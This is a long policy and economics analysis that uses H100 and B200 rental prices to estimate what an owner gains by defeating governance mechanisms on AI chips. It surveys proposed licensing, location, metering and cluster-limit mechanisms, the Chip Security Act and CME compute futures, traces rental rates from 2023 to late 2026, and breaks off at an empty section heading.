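# Rental prices of AI accelerators as a measure of what tampering with governed chips unlocks

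## Governed chips and the economic test for tamper resistance

An AI accelerator is a processor that specialises in the arithmetic behind AI models, chiefly the multiplication of large matrices. The best known is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what one developer of the most capable models uses for training. Cloud companies rent out much of this computing by the hour, so an accelerator-hour, meaning one hour's use of one AI chip, has a market price, which is a few dollars for an H100.

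That price might also help people design tamper-resistant chips. Governments that want to restrict who uses advanced chips, or for what, have begun to consider chips that enforce the restriction or at least report on it. Such a mechanism has to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, and a perfect guarantee is probably out of reach, so its designers need some idea of how much an attacker would gain by breaking it. The obvious estimate is the rent on the computing time that the attacker would free.

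A governed chip is an AI chip with a built-in mechanism that limits, sets conditions on or reports its use. Policy researchers call these mechanisms "hardware-enabled mechanisms", and O'Gara and colleagues use the term broadly to include network cards and switches, as well as changes to firmware (the low-level software on a chip) that need no new silicon. The general idea is old, and a primer from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites some everyday precedents (CNAS, 2024). iPhones use such mechanisms to block unauthorised applications, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

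Most chip security protects the user's secrets from outsiders, but on a governed chip the attacker may be the user, who has physical access to the hardware and plenty of time. "Tampering" here means defeating the governance mechanism on a chip that the attacker physically holds. A freed chip is a governed chip whose mechanism no longer works. Someone who rents chips abroad through a front company also evades the rules, but that is not tampering, and hardening the chip would not stop it.

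### The proposed mechanisms

Four proposals come up again and again.

- An expiring usage licence lets a chip do a fixed amount of work, after which the chip slows down or stops until the issuer signs a new licence.
- A location check estimates where a chip is from the time it takes to answer a signed challenge from servers in known places, since no signal travels faster than light.
- A usage meter counts operations, clock cycles or some similar quantity and signs the count with a key unique to the chip, so that a regulator can tell how much computing went into a model.
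- A cluster limit caps the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, which leaves small jobs alone but stops the owner from assembling a machine for frontier training.

What these withhold from the owner ranges from nearly all of the chip's output to nothing except the secrecy of its whereabouts.

The designs vary a good deal within each kind. Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), describes a licensing scheme from the research organisation RAND that would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. Petrie's design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would instead scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each separately checking for a current authorisation. According to Ansari, ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. For cluster limits, O'Gara and colleagues distinguish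 a fixed group of chips that can communicate freely only with one another from an adjustable cap that a regulator could raise or lower after the sale.

### What exists in late 2026

Most of these mechanisms are still only proposals. In April 2026, Ansari rated each one on a scale from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". The table lists those ratings alongside what companies had shipped or legislators had proposed by early December.

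| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Nearest thing in products or law |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring usage licence | Requires R&D | Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock features of certain Intel chips |
| Location check | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence; the pending Chip Security Act |
| Usage meter | Requires R&D | Performance counters on the H100, which Nvidia designed for debugging |
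| Cluster limit | Speculative on the chip; near-term in outside infrastructure | None on the chip |

Ansari, citing earlier work, estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have it. Even if work started promptly, such chips would not be in wide use until the first half of the 2030s. Anyone who sets a security standard for them is therefore guessing what chips that are not yet on sale will rent for in that period.

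Location verification is further along. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. According to Nvidia, data centre operators install a small program on their own servers to read the condition of the chips and send the data to a service that Nvidia runs. The product works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it cryptographically verifies that a chip is genuine and its configuration intact only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100, which has the most familiar rental price of any accelerator, is a Hopper chip and therefore doesn't get this check.

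The software monitors chips but cannot disable them or alter their behaviour, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling while operators could decline to install it. Nvidia has since made it harder to decline. In November 2026, the company made enrolment a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software of all neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators) outside the United States.

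Nvidia's condition on its cloud customers is easy to overrate. Nvidia said that over 100,000 chips were already covered, which is roughly the training fleet of a single frontier developer in O'Gara and colleagues' example. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company gave no starting date and did not say how it would verify locations during audits. The condition also does not obviously reach whoever ends up with smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer, for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that smuggling usually runs through a shell company or distributor in a third country, which re-exports the chips and then disappears.

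The Chip Security Act would make some of this a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of representatives introduced a companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026, but accounts of that version disagree about its location requirements. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a release from the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, lists mandatory location verification among the provisions. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026) describes a lighter bill that does not require manufacturers to implement location tracking or remote shut-off and accepts some of their existing security practices as sufficient.

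By December the Act was on course to be included in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Act would have the Commerce Department require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The "or" is consistent with both of the March readings. In November The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that the Trump administration was willing to discuss the three chip bills in the Senate's version but not to endorse them. In early December the last committee chairman who had not yet consented did so. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law.

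None of these measures is a usage licence, a meter or a cluster limit. The only mechanism backed by both a product and a bill leaves the chip running at full speed.

### How strong is strong enough

Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a property that hardware either has or lacks, as discussions of governed chips often do, and sorts attackers into three tiers. The first is commercial actors who want to save on licence fees or avoid reporting, the second is well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions, and the third is states with specialised semiconductor laboratories. For the first two tiers, hardware passes Ansari's purely economic test if circumvention costs more than compliance. For states, tampering need only leave evidence that inspectors can find later. This follows the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states have not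 diverted nuclear material.

The reason for the weaker standard is also partly economic. Ansari thinks a capable state can defeat the protection on one chip, but that repeating the physical work on thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive even for a state. Ansari worries more about a state compromising the design or the factory, which would affect a whole production run at once.

O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if it puts tampering beyond the capabilities and budget of every relevant attacker, and tamper-resistant if it raises the cost above the budgets of some attackers but not all. Tamper-evident measures don't prevent tampering but let an inspector detect it quickly and cheaply. The first two definitions depend on what an attacker can afford, whereas rental prices only help estimate what an attack is worth. A large company could afford to spend $50,000 on each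 chip it frees, but it would be foolish to do so for $20,000 of computing.

The willingness to spend also depends on the setting. O'Gara and colleagues take over three adversarial settings from Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024), in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report that CNAS published:

- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still do not want anyone to catch them.
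- In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out.

Aarne and colleagues add that commercial versions of these security features typically do not defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access, so the existing parts are little more than a starting point for the first setting.

Combining Ansari's tiers, which sort attackers by means, with these settings, which sort them by motive, reveals a weakness in the standard for states. Evidence of tampering deters a government that has signed an agreement and wants to appear compliant. It does little to deter an openly adversarial government, or the holder of a smuggled chip whom no inspector will ever visit, so deterrence has to come from the cost of the attack. The economic test therefore matters for more attackers than Ansari applies it to.

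Ansari's threat analysis attaches no sum of money to "more expensive than compliance", and O'Gara and colleagues' definitions include no budgets. Ansari does quote Brass and Aarne's estimate that the defender's servers for a location-checking network would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, but gives no matching estimate for the attacker.

### The argument from rental prices

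Rental prices seem to fill the gap, but they slightly change Ansari's comparison, which weighs the cost of circumvention against the cost of compliance. A rental rate can stand in for the cost of compliance only when complying means doing without the computing altogether, as it would for the holder of a smuggled chip that will not run. The cost of compliance is then the value of the computing forgone. If complying means a licence fee or some paperwork, its cost is that fee or the staff time, which has little to do with the rent on an accelerator.

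With that granted, the argument has four premises:

1. Tampering with a governed chip yields accelerator-hours that the attacker would otherwise not have.
2. Each of those hours is worth its market rate, the rental price in an open market.
3. The payoff from tampering is therefore the market rate multiplied by the number of hours.
4. A mechanism is strong enough if defeating it costs more than that payoff.

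Let *r* be the market rate, *h* the number of hours a freed chip will run, and *c* the cost of tampering per chip. The attacker's break-even cost per chip is *r* × *h*, so the mechanism is strong enough when *c* > *r* × *h*.

Rental rates are an appealing measure because they are public, change with the market, and don't require the analyst to guess at the plans of a smuggler or a foreign ministry. A designer who knew *r* and *h* could give an engineer a target in dollars.

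The cost term is less simple than the single letter suggests. An attacker first has to find a method that works, at a one-off cost *F*, and then apply it to each chip at a further cost *v*. Over *n* chips the cost per chip is

*c* = *F*/*n* + *v*.

For a handful of chips *F* dominates, and nearly any serious mechanism passes the test. For a fleet of 100,000 the first term approaches zero, and the mechanism's strength depends almost entirely on *v*. This is why Ansari stresses whether attacks scale. It also explains two of the defences that O'Gara and colleagues suggest. Materials that are hard to work with raise *v*, and new chip generations that patch known weaknesses, perhaps every two years, make the attacker pay *F* again. Cluster limits are a harder case, because compromising only a few devices may benefit a whole fleet, and the cost per tampered chip then overstates the cost per useful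 hour.

The other premises also have weaknesses. Contrary to the first premise, defeating Fleet Intelligence would provide concealment but no extra hours, because it withholds no computing. O'Gara and colleagues expect that covert evasion could bring military as well as economic advantages, and an hourly rental quote presumably doesn't include the value of the military ones. The number of hours depends on how long a chip stays worth running, which they assume is around three years, and on how much of that time it sits idle. These problems don't defeat the argument by themselves, since a figure that is wrong by a known amount in a known direction can still set a useful floor. The rest of the text tests whether the errors are of that kind, beginning with the rental rate.

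## What counts as the price of an accelerator-hour

On 9 June 2026 Amazon listed an hour on an H100 at $1.78 and Microsoft listed one at $12.29. Both prices are for one-eighth of an eight-chip server. Either could serve as *r* in the break-even formula, but the payoff from tampering would be almost seven times as large with Microsoft's price as with Amazon's.

Most of that gap comes from differences in the rental terms. Amazon can take the $1.78 server back at very short notice, while Microsoft's customer can keep the $12.29 one for as long as they pay. Other customers commit to a year or more and negotiate a price that usually stays private.

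### What each kind of rate buys

An on-demand rate is the hourly price with no commitment and no planned interruption. The customer can start whenever the provider has a free chip and stop at will, which leaves the provider to find the next customer. Providers usually fix this price and leave it alone for long stretches, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). If too many chips stand idle they cut it, and if every chip is busy they raise it. A chart of posted on-demand prices is therefore flat for months and then jumps, and the share of chips in use tells more about demand than the price does. (SemiAnalysis is a research firm that covers the chip industry. It also sells rental price data and helps AI labs find chips to rent, so it has a stake in the market it describes.)

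A spot rate is the hourly price of spare capacity that the provider may take back at short notice. *SPOTLIGHT* (Lai, An and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training image generators with such capacity, puts the notice at 30 to 120 seconds, depending on the provider. The customer has to save work continually or accept losing some of it.

A contract rate is the hourly price under a commitment of months or years. Contracts account for most of the money in the market. SemiAnalysis says most rentals run for at least six months, and most large neoclouds prefer a year or longer. One-year contracts go mainly to customers other than AI labs, and to large buyers who can't find enough capacity elsewhere. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year price the most sensitive sign of a shortage. AI labs sign the four- and five-year deals, taking clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, or roughly 24,000 or 48,000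 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

A contract customer gives up the freedom to leave and typically pays a quarter of the rent in advance, in return for a known price and an assured supply. A lab that signs for a whole cluster can also influence its storage, processors and networking. The provider gets an income it can borrow against. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Agora*, describe this capacity as "priced by the deal rather than the meter".

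All of these prices are for time on a chip, regardless of what the chip does in that time. McDougall and colleagues ran eight language models on a server with eight B200s, the generation after the H100, and found that the use of a single resource, such as memory bandwidth, varied by up to 45 times between workloads. At a flat hourly rate, all of these workloads cost the same per hour. How much useful computing an attacker gets from an accelerator-hour therefore depends partly on how the attacker uses the chip.

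### The spread on one day

Lai and colleagues took the prices for 9 June from the public price lists of three hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies. The table shows each server's hourly price divided by eight, because each server has eight H100s.

| Company | Standard (on-demand) | Spot | Discount for spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $6.88 | $1.78 | 74% |
| Google | $11.06 | $4.98 | 55% |
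| Microsoft | $12.29 | $2.27 | 82% |

The standard prices average $10.08. Lai and colleagues give a spot average of $2.87, but this counts Amazon twice because it includes a second Amazon price, $2.47 for a server with a single H100. The spot average for eight-chip servers alone is $3.01. The difference is small, but neither the standard nor the spot average is weighted by how many hours each company rents out. The standard average is also far from what any customer pays, since Amazon's price is 44% below Microsoft's.

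In their cost comparison, Lai and colleagues call the $10.08 chips "reserved", which in cloud computing often means discounted in exchange for a long commitment. But their appendix makes clear that the price is on-demand.

Neoclouds charge far less than hyperscalers. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts on-demand H100s at $2.20 to $3.00 in January 2026, the last month before they sold out, and one-year contracts at $2.10 to $2.70 in April. These ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of prices that SemiAnalysis collects largely by polling neoclouds and their customers. The hyperscalers' average standard price in June was about four times the middle of April's one-year range. Rents were rising in those months, so comparing prices on the same day would probably show a somewhat smaller multiple.

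### Why hyperscalers charge several times more

Prices differ partly because the products differ. A hyperscaler's price covers a whole server, including its ordinary processors, memory and network cards, and the customer also gets access to the company's storage, security and support. McDougall and colleagues surveyed ten providers (six neoclouds and four hyperscalers) and found that several bill separately for the AI chip, the processor and the memory, so a low headline rate may leave out things that another company includes.

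Renting out only whole servers raises the minimum bill but doesn't seem to raise the price per chip. Amazon's standard eight-chip server cost $55.04 an hour. Its single-H100 spot server cost 39% more per chip than the eight-chip one, so small customers apparently pay extra to rent fewer than eight chips.

The hardware cannot account for most of the premium either. Amazon rents out the same model of machine, with the same processors and memory, for $55.04 on demand and $14.24 on spot terms. The extra $40.80 buys the assurance that Amazon will not take the machine back. Some of that presumably covers the cost of keeping servers idle so that on-demand customers can find one. Spot prices may well be below the full cost of a server, since Amazon earns nothing from an idle one. But part of the gap arises because $55.04 is a list price, which large customers negotiate down.

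Networking determines what the customer can do with the chips. In the servers Lai and colleagues used, H100s within one server exchanged data at 900 gigabytes per second over Nvidia's NVLink connection. The spot servers were connected to the outside at 50 gigabits (6.25 gigabytes) per second, less than a hundredth of that speed. Chips training a large model must constantly share results, so Lai and colleagues trained on a stable server and used the spot chips only to generate sample images, which each chip or pair of chips can do alone.

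That restriction reduces the discount. Under the usual division of labour, the spot chips sat idle for 47% of the time while training ran elsewhere, so a rate of $2.87 an hour became $5.42 per hour of useful work. Interruptions waste more chip time when a job needs more than one chip, because the job can't run on the chips that remain. Lai and colleagues replayed a record of real interruptions on four two-chip servers, for jobs that needed both chips, and found that more than a fifth of the available chips were unusable for over half of the time. The record did not show which server each interruption hit, so they spread the interruptions evenly. Their system, which finds other work for idle chips and regroups them quickly, kept spot chips busy 99% of the time in one test. Someone who can reorganise the work around interruptions gets nearly the whole discount, but only if most of the work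 can be split into independent pieces.

Large linked clusters are themselves scarce. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out entirely. Some of the biggest neoclouds had stopped renting single servers. Multiplying the hourly price of a single server by a thousand therefore doesn't give the price of a thousand-server cluster, which may not be available at all.

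### Asking prices and prices paid

Nearly every publicly available rental price is an asking price. SemiAnalysis warns that buyers may not pay the prices hyperscalers and neoclouds post, and that posted prices often change only after the contract market has moved. Carmen Li, chief executive of the price-data company Silicon Data, says in an announcement by CME Group (2026) that two companies buying identical capacity could pay wildly different prices and never find out. Li has a commercial interest in this claim, but the American futures regulator holds a similar view of the market.

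Asking prices are too high when chips are plentiful and too low when they are scarce, so an analyst can't treat them as a ceiling. Before late 2025, neoclouds had spare chips and competed on price, so a customer with a large order could expect to pay less than the posted rate. In the shortage that followed, many providers had no on-demand chips left to rent. SemiAnalysis' price table lists on-demand H100s as "Sold Out" from February 2026. If an hour is listed at $3 but sold out, it is presumably worth more than $3 to customers still looking for one.

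Spot prices adjust faster, and in a shortage they can lose their discount. SemiAnalysis describes customers competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200s on spot terms, more than any of the three hyperscalers' standard prices for an H100 in June. The B200 is a faster chip, and this is an anecdote from a firm that was itself trying to find capacity for clients, but it is a good reason not to assume that spot prices are low.

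### How the indexes are built

Several companies boil these prices down to one number, and each leaves out a different part of the market.

Silicon Data publishes what CME Group (2026) describes as daily benchmarks of on-demand rental rates. Daily figures are convenient for traders, but providers change on-demand prices less often than other rental prices, and most rental spending is outside the on-demand market. An on-demand index can therefore miss a change in what large customers pay until providers update their price lists. The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, and DRW's founder, Don Wilson, expects compute to become the largest commodity in the world. DRW has an interest in people trading on the index, though that doesn't make the index wrong.

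SemiAnalysis' one-year index measures the contract market directly. Each month the firm surveys more than 100 market participants, including neoclouds and buyers, reports the middle half of their answers, and checks the result against transaction data and deals it arranges itself. The single figures it quotes are the midpoints of these ranges, so the $2.35 for March 2026 is halfway between $2.00 and $2.70. The index is probably the closest public approximation to what a serious customer pays for H100s. However, it depends on people reporting their own prices honestly to a firm that brokers deals, and outsiders can't check the individual answers. It also doesn't cover four- and five-year deals, which make up a very large share of the neoclouds' business.

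For its hourly composite, SemiAnalysis collects prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers, reduces them to one price per provider per hour, and averages them with more weight on the hyperscalers. It also blends the contract survey into the H100 composite, phasing in each new result gradually, but uses no survey for the A100 and B200 versions. If a source misses an hour, the system uses its last price for a while, and it rejects implausible jumps.

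The composite was $2.80 an hour in March 2026. Hyperscalers' standard prices are $7 to $12 an hour, so an average that relied heavily on them could hardly have been so low. The hyperscaler prices in the composite must therefore be mostly spot prices, which fits the firm's stated preference for sources whose prices move. This means the composite blends interruptible and committed hours, and no customer can rent a chip on those blended terms. It also obscures changes in any one part of the market. It was four cents lower in March than in October 2025, although one-year contract prices had risen by almost 40%.

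GetDeploying, a website that compares cloud providers, publishes medians of listed prices. A median limits the effect of one expensive hyperscaler, but it still summarizes asking prices, and an unweighted median counts small and large providers equally.

For an analyst of tampering, the kind of rate an index tracks matters more than whether it updates hourly or monthly, especially when the chips in question will run for years.

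### Futures on rent

A futures contract lets two parties fix a price now for a later date. In May 2026 CME Group, which runs several of the main American futures exchanges, announced that it would launch futures on AI chip rents. In August its *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) scheduled an H100 contract and a B200 contract to start trading on 5 October, subject to regulatory review. Each contract would represent a month's rent on one kind of chip and follow Silicon Data's index for that chip.

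A futures market for accelerator-hours would be well suited to measuring what tampering unlocks, because whoever holds a chip freed from its controls gains future hours of use, and futures would give those hours a public price. For now, analysts have to guess the value of those hours from today's rental prices.

The launch did not happen on time. The regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), issued a request for comment on 19 August, with replies due by 20 October (Baker Botts, *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives*, 2026). The request proposes no new rules (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, *Great Question. Let's Break It Down*, 2026). The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, called it a first step towards "clear rules of the road" in a press release that Markets Media carried. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the length of the review when Kalshi,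 an exchange for bets on future events, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*, 2026). Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval by early October.

By late October, the CFTC had received more than 100 responses and the exchanges were still preparing to launch (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). The CFTC does not appear to have announced a decision since.

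The CFTC's reasons for caution apply equally to anyone who uses a rental index as the value of a freed hour. An American exchange may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, which it can certify itself or ask the CFTC to approve. The CFTC expects most compute futures to settle in cash because delivering computing time is awkward, so a contract can be no more reliable than the index that determines the payment. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) takes the preliminary view that most prices are set in opaque private deals, that a few dominant companies may be able to influence them, and that they vary dramatically by provider, region and type of contract. The CFTC also doubts that compute is yet uniform enough, or traded enough, to behave like an ordinary commodity.

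Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* notes that a company hedging with futures may find that the index does not track the capacity it actually uses. An analyst who values a smuggled cluster by an on-demand index runs the same risk, but does not lose money when the estimate is wrong.

Even if the contracts start trading, they will be for the H100 and B200. Ansari estimates that governed chips with on-chip meters will not be in wide use before the 2030s, by which time both models will be old.

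### Which rate fits which attacker

The right rate is the price of the nearest legal substitute for what the attacker would get. Someone who expects to run hundreds or thousands of freed chips for a year would otherwise have to rent a cluster on contract, so the contract rate fits best. Most business is also done at contract rates, which in April 2026 were $2.10 to $2.70 an hour for an H100.

Chips are worth less to someone who may lose them at any moment. An owner who has to shut the chips down whenever an inspector is due can only run work that survives sudden interruption, as a spot customer does. The spot rate is then the better estimate of what each hour is worth.

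The spot rate does not account for the hours that the attacker never gets. A spot customer stops paying when Amazon takes the server back and can look for another one, whereas the owner of a seized chip loses everything it would have produced. That loss belongs in *h*, the number of hours, so an analyst who uses the spot rate but still assumes the attacker runs the chips for three full years has left out most of the risk. An attacker who faces a single possible raid at some point in the year can still train a model for weeks without interruption, and I am inclined to think the contract rate with fewer hours describes them better than the spot rate.

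An attacker who plans to rent out the freed chips is selling accelerator-hours, not replacing hours they would otherwise buy. Customers would expect a price near the bottom of the market, because the provider would have no reputation, no support staff and good reasons to disappear. Defeating a cluster limit lets separate servers work as a linked cluster, so the gain per hour is the difference in rent between the two. None of the indexes measures that difference.

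The hyperscalers' standard rate is the wrong price to use for almost anyone who tampers with governed chips. It covers immediate access to a server, rentals as short as an afternoon, and support from a large company. Someone who has gone to the trouble of acquiring chips and tampering with them isn't looking for those services.

The choice of price can decide whether a mechanism passes the economic test. Suppose tampering costs $5,000 per chip and frees 1,000 hours. Those hours are worth $2,400 at the middle of the April contract range, so the attack loses money. They are worth $12,290 at Microsoft's standard price, which makes the same mechanism look far too weak.

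A designer often won't know who the attacker will be, but the contract rate is still the sensible default. Only an attacker with thousands of chips seriously threatens the mechanism, because the one-off cost of finding a tampering method is spread over the fleet, and people who need that many chips rent them by contract. Guessing too low produces a mechanism that fails, so the designer should start from the top of the contract range rather than the midpoint.

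## How rental rates fell from 2023 to 2025 and rose in 2026

The one-year contract rate for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. H100 rental rates had been falling for about two years before that, and most people in the industry expected them to keep falling.

No single series covers the whole period. *$2 H100s*, written in 2024 by Eugene Cheah, gives the fullest account of the early years and explains how rents had collapsed since 2023. Cheah co-founded Featherless.AI, a company that runs openly available AI models for paying customers. The records for 2025 and 2026 are better. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a large price cut in June 2025, the neocloud Nebius publishes a detailed price list, and SemiAnalysis surveys one-year contracts every month.

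The table gives each kind of rate its own column, because a single series that switched between kinds would show price changes that no customer experienced. All prices are for one H100-hour.

| Date | Going rate, terms unstated (Cheah) | Three- to five-year reservation (Cheah) | Amazon, on-demand | Nebius, on-demand | One-year contract, midpoint (SemiAnalysis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4.70, then over $8 | $4 or more | | | |
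| Early 2024 | $2.85 | | | | |
| Later in 2024 | | $2.85 or more | | | |
| May 2025 | | | $12.29 | | |
| June 2025 | | | $6.88 | | |
| October 2025 | | | | $2.95 | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | | | | | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | | | | | $2.40 |
| Mid-2026 | | | $6.88 | $3.85 | |
| October 2026 | | | $6.88 | $4.50 | |

Amazon's $12.29 is calculated from a later price. AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025) gives the cut in the on-demand H100 price as 44%, and Amazon was charging $6.88 a year later. If the price did not change after the cut, it was $6.88 ÷ 0.56, or $12.29, before the cut. Microsoft also listed $12.29 in June 2026. Spheron (2026), which rents out chips itself, found the same Microsoft price in July, so Microsoft apparently never matched Amazon's cut.

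### The fall

In 2023 dozens of start-ups wanted to train their own large models, and there weren't enough H100s for all of them. Cheah says rents began at about $4.70 an hour and went above $8. He doesn't name a provider that charged $8 or say how long the rental lasted, so the figure is best treated as what the most desperate customers paid, not the market rate. For most of the year, he writes, it felt as though prices would always stay above $4.70 unless the customer made a huge down payment. At the start of 2024 several providers were charging about $2.85.

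The drop from $4.70 to $2.85 is 39% in less than a year. Cheah puts the general decline at 40% a year or more, especially for small clusters. Long reservations fell more slowly, from "$4+" to "$2.85+", or about 29% in roughly a year, though both figures are the bottom of a range. A yearly rate isn't meaningful for Amazon's list price, which fell in a single step, and the Nebius and one-year contract columns start too late to calculate one.

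By August 2024, customers could rent a small number of H100s at auction for a few days or weeks at $1 to $2 an hour. The drop of about 80% from the $8 rate of 2023 overstates the fall in price for comparable rentals, because the customers who paid $8 were rushing to train a model before their next funding round and would have had little use for a week on a spare server. Cheah expected large clusters to keep renting for $2.90 or more.

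Amazon's cut came later and was unusually large for a hyperscaler. On-demand prices fell by 44% for the H100, 33% for the older A100 and 25% for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Customers who committed to one or three years of H100 spending got 25% to 45% off. The cuts were slightly smaller for servers that didn't run Amazon's own version of Linux, according to AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025).

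AWS attributed the cut to its own falling costs, but it also said in the announcement that demand for these chips had outpaced the industry's supply. A company that is short of chips doesn't usually cut their price by almost half. At the same time, AWS made large numbers of on-demand H100s available in Mumbai, Tokyo, Jakarta and São Paulo, which suggests it had some to spare. Competition from neoclouds, which were charging a fraction of $12.29, probably explains the cut better than falling costs do.

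### Why rents fell

The simplest cause was late supply. Customers waited six months or more for H100s in 2023, and the chips arrived after the rush that prompted the orders. But Cheah puts more weight on what customers did with the chips they had already reserved.

In 2023, providers that remembered earlier busts in cryptocurrency mining pushed customers to sign contracts for three to five years and pay 50% to 100% in advance. Many of those customers then gave up training their own models, because free ones such as Meta's Llama 3 were good enough to adapt. Adapting a model usually takes one to four servers, whereas training even a small one from scratch takes 16 or more. A start-up that had prepaid $4 an hour for three years could not get the money back, so it was better off subletting a chip for $1.50 an hour than leaving it idle. Resale marketplaces collected these offers, and their auctions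 pulled down other rental prices.

Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams worldwide were looking for 16 or more H100 servers for training, and that more than 50 clusters of that size existed. Meanwhile, the largest developers were leaving the public clouds for their own clusters. The estimates come from one person, whose company gained from cheap chips, but oversupply is a plausible explanation and fits the prices.

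Newer chips explain only part of the fall. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, was only starting to reach customers when Cheah wrote, and the going rate had already dropped well below its 2023 level. There were cheaper alternatives for running finished models, such as Nvidia's own L40S, which offered a third of the H100's performance at a fifth of the price. In 2025 the prospect of Blackwell probably also pushed rates down, since SemiAnalysis describes neoclouds competing to keep their chips busy before the next generation could undercut them. But if obsolescence alone had caused the fall, it would have hit the older A100 hardest, and Amazon cut the H100's price by more, though it may have marked the A100 down earlier.

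### The reversal

The one-year contract rate passed $2 in late January 2026 and rose another 15% to 20% by the second half of February. SemiAnalysis expected a further 15% to 20% by the end of March, which would have taken the rate to at least $2.65. The middle of its April range was $2.40, so the rise seems to have slowed in the spring. By then some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, a few of them for four years.

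On-demand list prices were slower to change. Nebius changed how it itemised its bills in October 2025 but told customers that their hourly totals would stay the same, so its H100 price was still $2.95 in late May 2026. Nebius then raised that price to $3.85 and its interruptible rate by 51% from $1.25, according to *Nebius-Aktie stark* (Ludwig, Kurschat and Schneider, 2026).

CNA's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that Nebius announced a second price increase in September, raising selected Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) gives the prices of individual chips, taken from an email that customers posted online. The H100 rose to $4.50, the H200 to $5.40 and the B200, a Blackwell chip, to $8.50. Each had cost about a third less in May.

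Amazon kept its on-demand H100 price unchanged all year. *Is Compute the New Oil?* (Westenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon raised the price of Capacity Blocks, which reserve chips in advance for a fixed period, from $5.19 to $5.97 per H100-hour between August and October. Tracking only the on-demand price would miss this increase.

Spot prices for newer chips rose much further. Ornn's daily rental index put the B200 at $2.31 in early March. The venture capitalist Tunguz reported $4.95 six weeks later, and Tunguz's *How Large is the AI Circle?* (2026) gives the index price on 20 October as $8.77. The H100's price moved less. It reached a record $2.94 on Ornn's index on 25 May and then fell by 3% to 9%, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026).

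In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) used Ornn's data to compare rental prices with those at the start of the year. Asianet Newsable reports that prices had risen 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January.

Few providers earn the spot price on most of their chips. Tunguz compared Ornn's $8.77 with two figures derived from SpaceX's financial filings. They imply that SpaceX, which rents out AI chips, had negotiated about $5.27 per chip-hour and had so far realised $2.44. Those figures may include chips other than B200s, so the gap is only a rough guide. Still, the spot price can triple while most of the world's accelerators keep earning rates agreed a year or two earlier.

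The latest prices, from 28 November, are $2.95 for the H100, $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, a more powerful Blackwell chip, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). EconoTimes calls these "implied" prices and doesn't name the index, so they don't fit any of the table's columns. The H200's price had risen almost 15% in a week, while the B300's had fallen almost 6%, possibly because customers expected more B300s to arrive.

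### Indexes that disagree

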